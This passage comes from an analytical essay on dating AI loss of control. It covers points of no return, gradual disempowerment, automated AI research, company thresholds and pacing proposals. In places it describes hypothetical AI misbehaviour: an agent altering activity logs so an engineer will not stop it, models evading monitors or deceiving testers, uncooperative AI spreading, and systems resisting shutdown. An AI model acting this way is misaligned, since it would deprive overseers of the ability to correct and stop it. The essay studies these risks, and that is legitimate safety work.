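Kokotajlo answered that he meant a loss relative to the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when what is left has mostly dried up. That answer can be made exact. Let I(t) be the largest cut in the probability of an AI takeover that a given group could achieve by starting its best realistic plan at time t. Then:

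R(t) = I(t) / I(base year)

The point of no return at level k is the date when R(t) falls below k for good. A group that could lower the probability by 10 percentage points in 2026 passes its 10% level when its best plan would lower it by less than one point. If its influence shrinks by a fifth every year, it passes the 50% level after about three years and the 10% level after about ten. The phrase "the point of no return" describes this case poorly because the levels give different dates. It fits better if the group's influence holds steady until a single event destroys it, since every level then gives the same date. Kokotajlo's contained agent is closer to this sudden loss, and his booming economy is closer to the gradual decline.

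The forecaster has to fix the base year. If somebody's influence halves between 2026 and 2030, 10% of the 2030 level is only 5% of the 2026 level, so measuring from 2030 gives a later date for the same decline. The forecaster also has to specify whose influence is being measured. Kokotajlo wrote about "we AI risk reducers", who could lose all their influence over a government while the government still had plenty of its own. The word "realistic" is also needed. Without it, no point of no return would ever come, since in principle somebody could always type out the code of a safe superintelligence. Kokotajlo later added that a nuclear war or a pandemic could also end people's ability to act, and that forecasts about AI should count only the points of no return that AI causes.

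Some writers distinguish a hard point of no return, when AI systems can stop people from turning them off, from a soft one, when people could turn them off but won't want to, perhaps because they depend on the systems for their economy or defence, or have fallen in love with them. These writers argue that the soft point will probably come first and be about as hard to reverse. The firm in the previous section that would go bankrupt if it switched off its AI has passed a small soft point of its own, unless it can still hire people to do the AI's work.

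The obvious objection is that a lack of political will is a poor reason to say the point of no return has passed, because people can change their minds. A government that refuses to restrict AI this year might fall after a wave of unemployment, and an anti-AI party might win the election. China's leader could decide that superintelligence had to be stopped and make the whole state follow that policy.

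The best reply is to reserve the term for the loss of the institutions that could form such a will. If no government is independent enough to decide against AI, no election can restore the choice. This stricter definition puts the soft point later. It also makes the point hard to detect, because until a parliament tries to act, observers can't easily tell whether it is unwilling or unable. The will to act also has to return in time to be useful, and four years until the next election is a long time if the systems to be restricted are improving every few months.

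### Gradual disempowerment

Kokotajlo ended his essay by acknowledging that people might lose influence over the course of several years, and that the process might already have begun. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought to run, which gives people a second source of influence that Kulveit and colleagues think is easy to overlook "because we have never seen its absence". Both sources of influence weaken if AI does the work more cheaply.

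Most people have money to spend because somebody pays them to work. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures for the United States, where consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and labour's share had stayed near 60% for over a century. Once AI does most jobs, households lose their wage income, and businesses have less reason to make what households want. Firms that insist on close human supervision lose to firms that don't. When a job seems likely to be automated, fewer people train for it, which leaves fewer people able to do it.

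Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. This limited how harmful beliefs could become. AI systems that write, recommend and consume material could remove that limit by keeping such beliefs alive. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users shared the conversations, the press wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

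States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has pushed governments to educate their populations and give them political rights. Even a dictator needs security forces who will not refuse orders. A state that taxes AI companies and polices its citizens with machines needs its people much less. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes, already have some of this independence. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia, a high-income country. Saudi citizens can live comfortably on oil money and still have little say in how the country is run, which fits the theory better than poverty would.

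Kulveit and colleagues call this sort of outcome relative disempowerment. People may be richer than ever while their share of influence falls towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer get what they need, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Nobody has to plan any of this, and each AI system may follow its instructions exactly. A company delegates decisions because its competitors do, a ministry automates to save money, and a lonely person talks to a chatbot because it is always patient. Fixing one part of society can weaken another. For example, if a government taxes AI to support unemployed citizens, it relieves their poverty but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

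### Objections to the slow story

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may vanish but argues that people could still receive the income. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the humans who own the companies, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. That would concentrate power, but in a few humans rather than in AI systems. The paper sees no way for the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies to lose power if their AI advisers were honest with them, because these few dozen people would hear what was coming and could agree to stop it. It guesses that a world where alignment is solved and all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

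This is a strong objection to the claim that everybody loses, but it gives little comfort to anyone outside the few dozen. If forty people owned the world's productive machines and had other machines to protect their ownership, nearly all of humanity would have lost control. The International AI Safety Report's definition would still not apply, because the forty owners would control the machines, which would therefore not be outside "anyone's" control.

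The critic also tries to make the strongest case for the opposing view and finds it more convincing than expected. In that version, about 20 companies and several rival blocs compete to sell AI systems that flatter their users and play down distant risks. People adopt beliefs that justify relying on these systems. Those who insist on honest AI start fewer companies and control a shrinking share of the economy. Even powerful people end up with advisers who don't tell them what they are losing.

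The critic also argues that a slow problem can wait, because people will understand it better once it starts and will have powerful AI to help. That would be persuasive if people's ability to respond stayed constant, but according to the theory it declines, because companies that gain from automation will have more money for lobbying and states will have less need to listen to protesters. Who is right depends on how quickly people notice the problem compared with how quickly they lose the means to fix it, and nobody has measured either.

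Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the slow scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, with people as onlookers. In practice people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the path may branch or reverse. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for protection against AI. Skilled professionals threatened by AI may be better at organising than the textile workers were. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause a sudden break in society before the technology arrives, and calls this a "social singularity".

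The historical cases support only part of the argument. They show that resistance is likely but not that it works, since, as Jedlička says, the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. His stronger objection is that countries differ. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global and permanent, but the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI and protect workers in very different ways, so people in one bloc might keep influence that people in another had lost. The reply in *Gradual Disempowerment* is that countries which hold back will fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in the states where people have the least power. How far that is true depends on how fierce competition between states becomes, which is also where the critic of the economic argument expects the theory to fail.

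*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that considers giving AI agents their own corporations, argues that politics will protect people because they will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Few pessimists dispute that elections would continue. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which voters still elect representatives, but those representatives approve AI recommendations that no human can understand. The right to vote is good evidence of human control only as long as elected representatives can change what happens.

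Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, doubts a sudden takeover but gives a reason to expect a slow one. Today's AI agents are far more capable than they are reliable, which he thinks protects people for now. People usually close such a gap by adapting the surroundings. The driverless taxi company Waymo began in suburbs of Phoenix with new roads, a grid layout and predictable sunshine. Skorburg expects employers to rebuild human work around AI in a similar way. If they do, removing the AI will mean rebuilding the work again, and dependence will grow even if the systems never misbehave.

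### Dating a slow process

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have permanently lost any realistic means of getting it back. Delegating work to AI does not by itself amount to disempowerment. The two conditions can be met on different dates, and the later date is the point of no return. For example, people might have very little influence by 2040 but still be able to recover it until 2050, when the last officials who know how to run a ministry without AI retire.

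A forecaster could test this by asking whether a national legislature could take a major function, such as welfare payments or air defence, back from AI within two years without the service collapsing. The first year in which no large country could do so, and none ever could again, would be a defensible date for the slow process. The forecaster still has to choose a threshold, because the decline is continuous, and Russell's "loss-of-control transition" has no sharp boundary either. Kulveit and colleagues say that research has yet to identify the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened.

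The paper proposes measurements that could help, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. Some familiar statistics could mislead. In a simplified model illustrated in the paper, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so they would look reassuring until quite late. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests another reason the warning signs could appear late. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. During that period, employment figures would still count the humans in those teams, even if they decided very little.

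That study also looks for disempowerment in individual users, such as people whose reliance on a chatbot distorts their picture of reality or leads them to act against their own values. This is easier to observe than the decline of a parliament, but such a person can recover by no longer using the chatbot. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins in culture, because people use their values to govern the economy and the state. If so, the earliest warnings would appear in culture rather than in wages. As evidence, the paper says that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites only one work, from 2014, for this large claim.

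Some parts of the process may have their own deadlines. The token-tax paper argues that governments must pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. This would be a point of no return for one policy, and it could pass long before people lost influence in general.

Few writers give dates for any of this. The paper on policy myopia describes democratic substance vanishing over "thirty-year horizons", but that figure is part of a scenario, not the result of a calculation. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, puts the chance of "doom", meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80% by 2100. That estimate is as consistent with a collapse in 2035 as with one in 2095. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* warns that the process is "gradual" only compared with a sudden takeover,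 and could take just a few years.

### Restating a takeover forecast

For takeovers that do happen visibly, simple arithmetic shows how much the choice of date matters. The following numbers are an illustration and not anybody's forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of a visible takeover by the end of 2030, 20% by 2035, 35% by 2040, 45% by 2045 and 50% by 2050. The forecaster also thinks that half of all takeovers would be sudden, with the point of no return in the same year, and that in the other half it would come five years earlier. If N is the point of no return and T is the takeover, then:

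P(N by year t) = ½ × P(T by year t) + ½ × P(T by year t + 5)

| By the end of | Visible takeover | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5% | 12.5% |
| 2035 | 20% | 27.5% |
| 2040 | 35% | 40% |
| 2045 | 45% | 47.5% |

The chance by 2030 more than doubles, while the chance by 2045 hardly changes. Restating the forecast therefore matters most to people planning for the next few years, who were Kokotajlo's intended readers.

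If the takeover probability rises evenly between 2030 and 2035, it reaches 8% by the end of 2031, and the same assumptions then give a 4% chance that the point of no return will have passed by the end of 2026. A forecaster who is sure that people can still change the outcome therefore has to assume a shorter delay for the earliest takeovers. The calculation also leaves out cases where people lose the ability to affect the outcome but no takeover follows, perhaps because the AI systems turn out to be harmless. Including those cases would raise the figures for the point of no return, but forecasts of visible takeover don't contain the information needed to include them.

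## Losing control of AI self-improvement

In Kokotajlo's example of the booming economy, people run out of time because AI improves much faster than the methods for making it safe. The main reason to expect improvement that fast is the automation of AI R&D. Good imagined the process starting with a single ultraintelligent machine, but AI companies are handing over their research to AI piece by piece, so a forecaster has to say which pieces people must keep to stay in control.

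### The feedback loop

A company begins with a model that can do some of its research. It runs many copies, which write code, carry out experiments and analyse the results. They find better training data or methods, or ways to get more work out of the same chips, and the company uses these discoveries to train a successor. The successor is better at research, and the company may be able to run more copies of it on the same chips, so the next round takes less time. The process would be full recursive self-improvement, or full RSI, if AI systems did all of this without people, including designing and training each successor.

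Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how far the company had got toward AI self-improvement by the spring of 2026. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The work was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale production models.

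People still make most of the decisions about what to do next in AI research. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a detour and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged the answers. In April 2026, it preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But on another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

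### Whether the loop speeds up

The loop speeds up or fades depending on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Software efficiency here means the amount of useful AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort, counted from the beginning, doubles once. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that doubling software efficiency also doubles the effort that goes into research each month. Then:

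time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

The factor 2^(1/r) is how much more effort the next doubling of efficiency needs than the last one did. The division by 2 is there because the AI now works twice as fast. If r is exactly 1, each doubling needs twice the effort and gets it at twice the rate, so progress continues at a steady pace. Above 1 the loop accelerates, and below 1 it slows down. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three go like this:

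| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 90 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months | about 15 months |

If r stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. That is impossible, so r has to fall at some point, and the practical question is how far software improves before r drops below 1. r is hard to estimate from a company's history because its research staff, chips and help from AI all grew at the same time. Progress could continue even with r below 1, because companies also buy more chips.

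The formula leaves out several things that would slow progress. Testing an idea for a better model usually means training at least a small model, which takes chips. If a company had ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips, many of them would have to wait to run their experiments. Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time, however capable the researcher is. The parts of a process that can't be sped up limit its overall speed, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. If 90% of a project's time is thinking and coding and 10% is waiting, doing the thinking and coding a hundred times faster makes the whole project only about nine times faster.

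The time it takes to train a new model from scratch limits how often a company can produce a new generation, but the company can keep improving its existing model with further training and better tools in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what happens if a company delays pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks while its other research continues. Dangerous capabilities arrived only two or three days later at the median, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate, though no company has yet run the self-improvement loop at the speeds the model describes.

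Human review also slows AI self-improvement. Anthropic reports that its engineers now produce so much code with Claude that human review has become a bottleneck. A company could remove this bottleneck by having AI review the code, and competition gives it a reason to. But unlike a shortage of chips, human review is also one of the ways people control the process.

### What people would have to keep

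The value of r measures how fast AI improves, not whether humans control the process. One company's AI might do all the research, while its staff take a month to study each proposed successor and sometimes refuse to train it. At a second company, people might still write a third of the code, but managers approve every training run from an AI-written summary they can't check. The first company is more automated, but its staff have more control. Humans can also lose control when AI improves slowly, if each model passes on a flaw that nobody finds.

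Human control of AI self-improvement has at least four parts: deciding whether to train a successor, understanding what changed, checking the successor's aims, and being able to stop the process.

Training a frontier model from scratch takes a large share of a company's chips for weeks, so people have a clear opportunity to decide against it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic used this opportunity in the autumn of 2026 to delay pretraining its next model by six weeks. People would lose control of this decision if agents could assign chips and start training runs on their own. They could also lose it less noticeably, if models improved through hundreds of small updates that managers considered too minor to discuss. Engineers might still understand each update, test the result and shut it down, even though people no longer decided whether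 to go ahead.

Developers seem likely to lose their understanding of the work before they lose the ability to stop their models. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A company in that position can still stop its models but, like Wiener's operator, is less likely to know when it should.

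Checking a successor's aims is a separate job from understanding the research. An engineer might know which new training data improved a model's coding without knowing how the same data changed its aims. People lose the ability to check aims when a model with bad aims passes the same tests as a model with good ones, possibly because it behaves differently when tested. They could also lose it by leaving the tests to an older model that has the same bad aims. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in present models could accumulate over generations, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lose control. It also says that well-aligned models could find better safety methods than people have, or be wise enough to halt development if they can't.

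Good aims don't guarantee the other parts of control. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, whom VandeHei and Allen quote, wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

Losing the ability to stop is the most serious loss, because the other three abilities are of little use without it. A committee's refusal to approve a successor has no effect if the AI can train one anyway. So far companies have been able to stop themselves. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman says that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But nobody can stop all the companies at once, and Anthropic acknowledges that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change which company was in front. Even if every company can stop its own training, nobody controls the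 loop as a whole, as with the thousand banks that each have a switch for their own trading system.

If loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems, only the last of the four losses meets that definition by itself. A company that no longer understands what changed may still be able to go back to last year's model. How long that remains possible depends on whether the old model, and the people who understood it, are still good enough to run the business.

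### The companies' own thresholds

Frontier developers have written policies that set how much AI research a model can do before the company must take extra precautions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. The descriptions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels below paraphrase the companies' 2025 policies.

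| Company and level | What a model has to do | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in November 2026 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or make progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra one level lower |
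| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Not reached, October 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Not reached, October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Double the speed of progress | No rating found for late 2026 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, said that none of the company's new models reached High for self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra had reached it by 17 November, while a sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, had not. The Google DeepMind ratings come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, as summarised by the forecasting site FutureSearch (2026). FutureSearch puts the chance of DeepMind reporting a crossing before the end of 2027 at roughly 31%. For Anthropic,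 the closest thing to a status is a November remark by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted by Lifland, that AI could not yet manage full RSI but might be able to soon. This leaves open whether AI has already doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, since a company could pass that mark long before its models could build successors alone.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* compares the companies' multiples and argues that OpenAI's test for Critical comes too late, because about three years' worth of progress could build up before it is met. That figure assumes that "several months" means about seven, since seven months at five times the normal speed make 35 months of progress. If OpenAI meant three months, the total would be 15 months of progress. The framework doesn't specify the number of months or precisely define a generational improvement, which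 supports the paper's other complaint, that nobody can measure the threshold. OpenAI also judges for itself whether a model meets the threshold. In the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, self-improvement was the only tracked category for which OpenAI used no external evaluators.

The critique suggests halting instead when an independent body finds that AI can complete tasks that take a person two months, half the time it tries. This threshold is clearer, but it may not be measurable yet. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model managed tasks of at least 16 hours in METR's tests, and that METR considered this close to the limit of what its existing tasks could measure. Two months of full-time work is about 20 times longer.

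All these thresholds measure ability or speed, not whether people understood the latest successor model or could have stopped it. A company could reach OpenAI's Critical threshold while its staff still checked every step, or lose track of its models' aims while progress was too slow to reach any policy's threshold.

Speed still matters for control because people need time to review each new model. Suppose a company needs 20 weeks to produce a new model and six weeks to review it. At five times the speed, production takes four weeks, and the next model is ready before anybody has finished reviewing the last one. The staff then have to shorten the review, hand part of it to AI, or make the research wait. Whether they have lost control depends on which they choose, so a threshold that compared production time with review time would be a better indicator of control than speed alone.

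### EleutherAI's model

*When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* (2026), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tries to model control directly. In its model, the work of building AI is divided among people, cooperative AI and uncooperative AI. People do most of the work at the start and a shrinking share later. People and cooperative AI produce monitoring technology and more cooperative AI. They also accidentally produce some uncooperative AI, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative AI produces more uncooperative AI and gets better at evading monitoring.

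People can fix only the misbehaviour they have observed. Better monitoring increases the share they observe, and evasion reduces it. In this model, evasion includes not only deliberate hiding but also the difficulty of keeping track of increasingly complicated systems.

EleutherAI set the model's parameters from public evidence and ran it forward on the assumption that companies carry on as they are. On the central path, about 25% of AI labour ends up uncooperative, and small changes to the assumptions tip the outcome into a full takeover. A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how a result can be so delicate. Suppose there are 1,000 units of cooperative AI labour, which leak 10 uncooperative units a month, and people find and fix 10% of the uncooperative units each month. The outcome then depends on how fast the uncooperative units multiply:

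| Monthly growth of uncooperative labour by itself | Where it settles | Share of all AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 units | 17% |
| 7% | about 333 units | 25% |
| 9% | 1,000 units | 50% |
| 10% or more | it never settles | rises towards 100% |

Going from 7% to 10% changes the outcome from a persistent nuisance to a takeover, and the two would be hard to tell apart from the early months alone. EleutherAI's model is more complicated because all its quantities change as automation grows.

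The 25% is a share of the work, not a one-in-four chance of losing control. It has no date because EleutherAI plots the outcomes against the growth of automation rather than against time. Getting a year from the model requires a separate forecast of how fast automation will grow.

There is almost no data on the forecasting model's most important parameter, the rate at which uncooperative AI multiplies. According to EleutherAI, nearly all the uncooperative behaviour seen today is leakage, and uncooperative models can't survive without human help. EleutherAI expects that to change and considers it most important to find out how. Until someone does, any estimate of the rate is close to a guess. The forecast also depends on the assumption that bad behaviour in one system produces more of it in others. This is plausible when an AI model trains its successor, but less obviously true of two models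 from rival companies with different faults.

In response to the complaint that a hidden problem can't be measured, EleutherAI proposes that companies archive old models and retest them with newer tools. If the new tools catch more misbehaviour in an old model, the old tests were missing it. If the amount detected stops rising, the auditors have probably found nearly everything. This is a good idea and fairly inexpensive, but it could give false comfort if every generation of tools had the same blind spot. EleutherAI admits that deception would corrupt the measurements first, but argues that a deceiver would find it much harder to change the underlying rates.

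### Where to hold the line

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories asked for preparations for a future slowdown, not an immediate one. They did not propose a threshold.

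The tools for a coordinated pause do not exist yet. Anthropic says a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. The participants would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides whether those conditions have been met. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the others verifiably did the same.

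Amodei (2026) wanted to start sooner, arguing in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines US legislation with five elements, including a speed limit to prevent full RSI. In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen, before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day waiting period itself.

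*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested this proposal in the AI Futures Project's model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but this proposal would not provide that much time. Lifland found that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two estimates agree, but this is weak confirmation because they use the same model. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement. If the law covered only models with "significantly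 greater capabilities", a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

The 14-day wait has drawn criticism. Häggström had earlier compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) changes the 50 to 85. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of RSI from a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

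These objections are right about the delay, but a waiting period could help even if it did not postpone superintelligence at all. People would have two or three months to test a model before it helped build its successor. That would help with two of the four parts of control, checking the model's aims and deciding whether to continue. It would do little for the third, understanding, because the older model would keep changing the code during the wait. It would also not help if the tests could not detect bad aims at all, since a model that can deceive its testers for 60 days can probably deceive them for 90.

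Lifland would rather pause AI R&D as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn how to build superintelligence safely. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks learning to build it safely will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a US law alone could not provide enough time. If Amodei is right about the technical problem, a few well-used months might matter a great deal.

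OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's. In it, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the plan, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of a limit that rises every time a company passes a test, unless someone outside the company sets the test and the company can fail it.

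According to VandeHei and Allen, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called more broadly for a global pact with a single principle, that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call on 30 November. The pact is easy to endorse because governments that define control differently can all sign it. A company could claim to comply if it had given up understanding its models but could still switch them off.

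David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on science and technology, rejects the approach. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford but start-ups can't. In remarks that VandeHei and Allen quote, he says that large laboratories with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but the many small custom models that businesses use cannot. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he objected specifically to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs, or calculations used in training, which is about a hundredth of the number used to train leading models.

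The objection is somewhat persuasive against compulsory audits, but much less so against the waiting period, which would burden the leading companies most because they would have a much better model to keep idle. A cutoff nearer 10²⁷ would spare most small developers and still cover the companies most likely to automate their own research. It would miss small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, which also worry safety advocates, but those models are unlikely to be used to run a frontier laboratory.

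Sacks had given a different answer in September, when he told the laboratories to slow down by themselves if they were worried and to leave the rest to product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A company can slow down by itself, as Anthropic did for 14 days, but it then risks falling behind competitors that don't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares some of Sacks's suspicion of Amodei, whose company was winning the race and preparing to go public when he called for a slowdown. But Karpf draws the opposite conclusion, that the industry should not be left to regulate itself.

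Liability works best when the company can pay for the harm and someone is still able to sue. It could make a developer more careful about an agent that deletes a customer's database. It is a weak deterrent against a permanent loss of control, where the damages might be many times what the company could pay. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz criticises much of Amodei's essay but agrees with him about this.

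## Losing control of systems that act strategically

A waiting period like Amodei's is useful only if a model behaves the same way after its tests as during them. An ordinary machine such as a boiler runs the same way whether or not an inspector is present, but an AI system might behave differently during tests if it acts strategically, which means choosing actions based on how people will respond. Strategic behaviour also includes hiding aims.

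Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's customer database. Deleting the wrong records because it misread an instruction is an error, and making a backup before changing anything is ordinary planning. Altering the activity log because an engineer who read it would stop the agent is strategic behaviour. An investigator could distinguish strategic behaviour from the other two by changing only whether the engineer can read the log. The agent would make the mistake and the backup either way, but altering a log that nobody reads would serve no purpose.

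Much strategic behaviour is harmless, such as wording an email politely to get a reply. Researchers worry mainly about scheming, which *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) defines, using wording from earlier work, as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". An agent can also deceive strangers to finish a job its operators gave it. This deception is strategic but not aimed at the operators, and the best evidence from 2026 is of this kind.

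### Could it, and would it?

A system's capability to evade correction is distinct from its propensity to try. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a system might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing how to reach the relevant commands. Another might be able to prevent it when asked but never attempt it otherwise.

People lose control to a strategic system only if it has both a tendency to try to evade their control and the ability to succeed, and a threshold for one is little guide to the other. For example, suppose two models each get 10,000 chances to evade their monitors. Model A tries 30% of the time and succeeds in 1% of its attempts, so it makes 3,000 attempts and succeeds in 30. Model B tries only 0.1% of the time but succeeds in 60% of its attempts, so it makes 10 attempts and succeeds in six. Developers can learn from 2,970 failed attempts by Model A but only four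 by Model B. Once a model like B exists, its developers may get very little further warning.

Capability is easier to test than propensity, because a tester can ask the model to attempt a task and see how far it gets. Propensity is what a model does unasked when it has the opportunity, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls measuring it "a significantly harder scientific problem". Low capability is reassuring whatever the model's propensity, but it can also hide that propensity, because a system that holds back only because it expects to fail will look well behaved until it becomes more capable.

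### The argument that capable systems will seek power

Joseph Carlsmith gave the most detailed version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and Stuart Russell made a similar one in *Human Compatible* (2019). The argument is that AI systems pursue goals, and most goals are easier to reach with more options and resources. It holds that some systems will have the wrong goals, and that people can't correct a system that is capable enough. Carlsmith limited the argument to highly capable systems that make plans and understand how power would help them carry out those plans. The argument also requires people to have strong incentives to build such systems, which hardly anyone disputes in 2026. Carlsmith later put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 above 10%.

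Summerfield and colleagues doubt that language models have goals in the required sense. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anybody. This is a good reason not to infer a lasting character from one transcript. But the argument depends on whether a system keeps adjusting its actions until it gets a particular result, not on whether it wants anything. Companies now sell agents that do this for hours at a time, and such a system can be dangerous without wanting to do harm. The objection is stronger against the idea that models have long-term aims, because a goal that disappears when a task ends gives a system far less reason to gather power than one that lasts for years.

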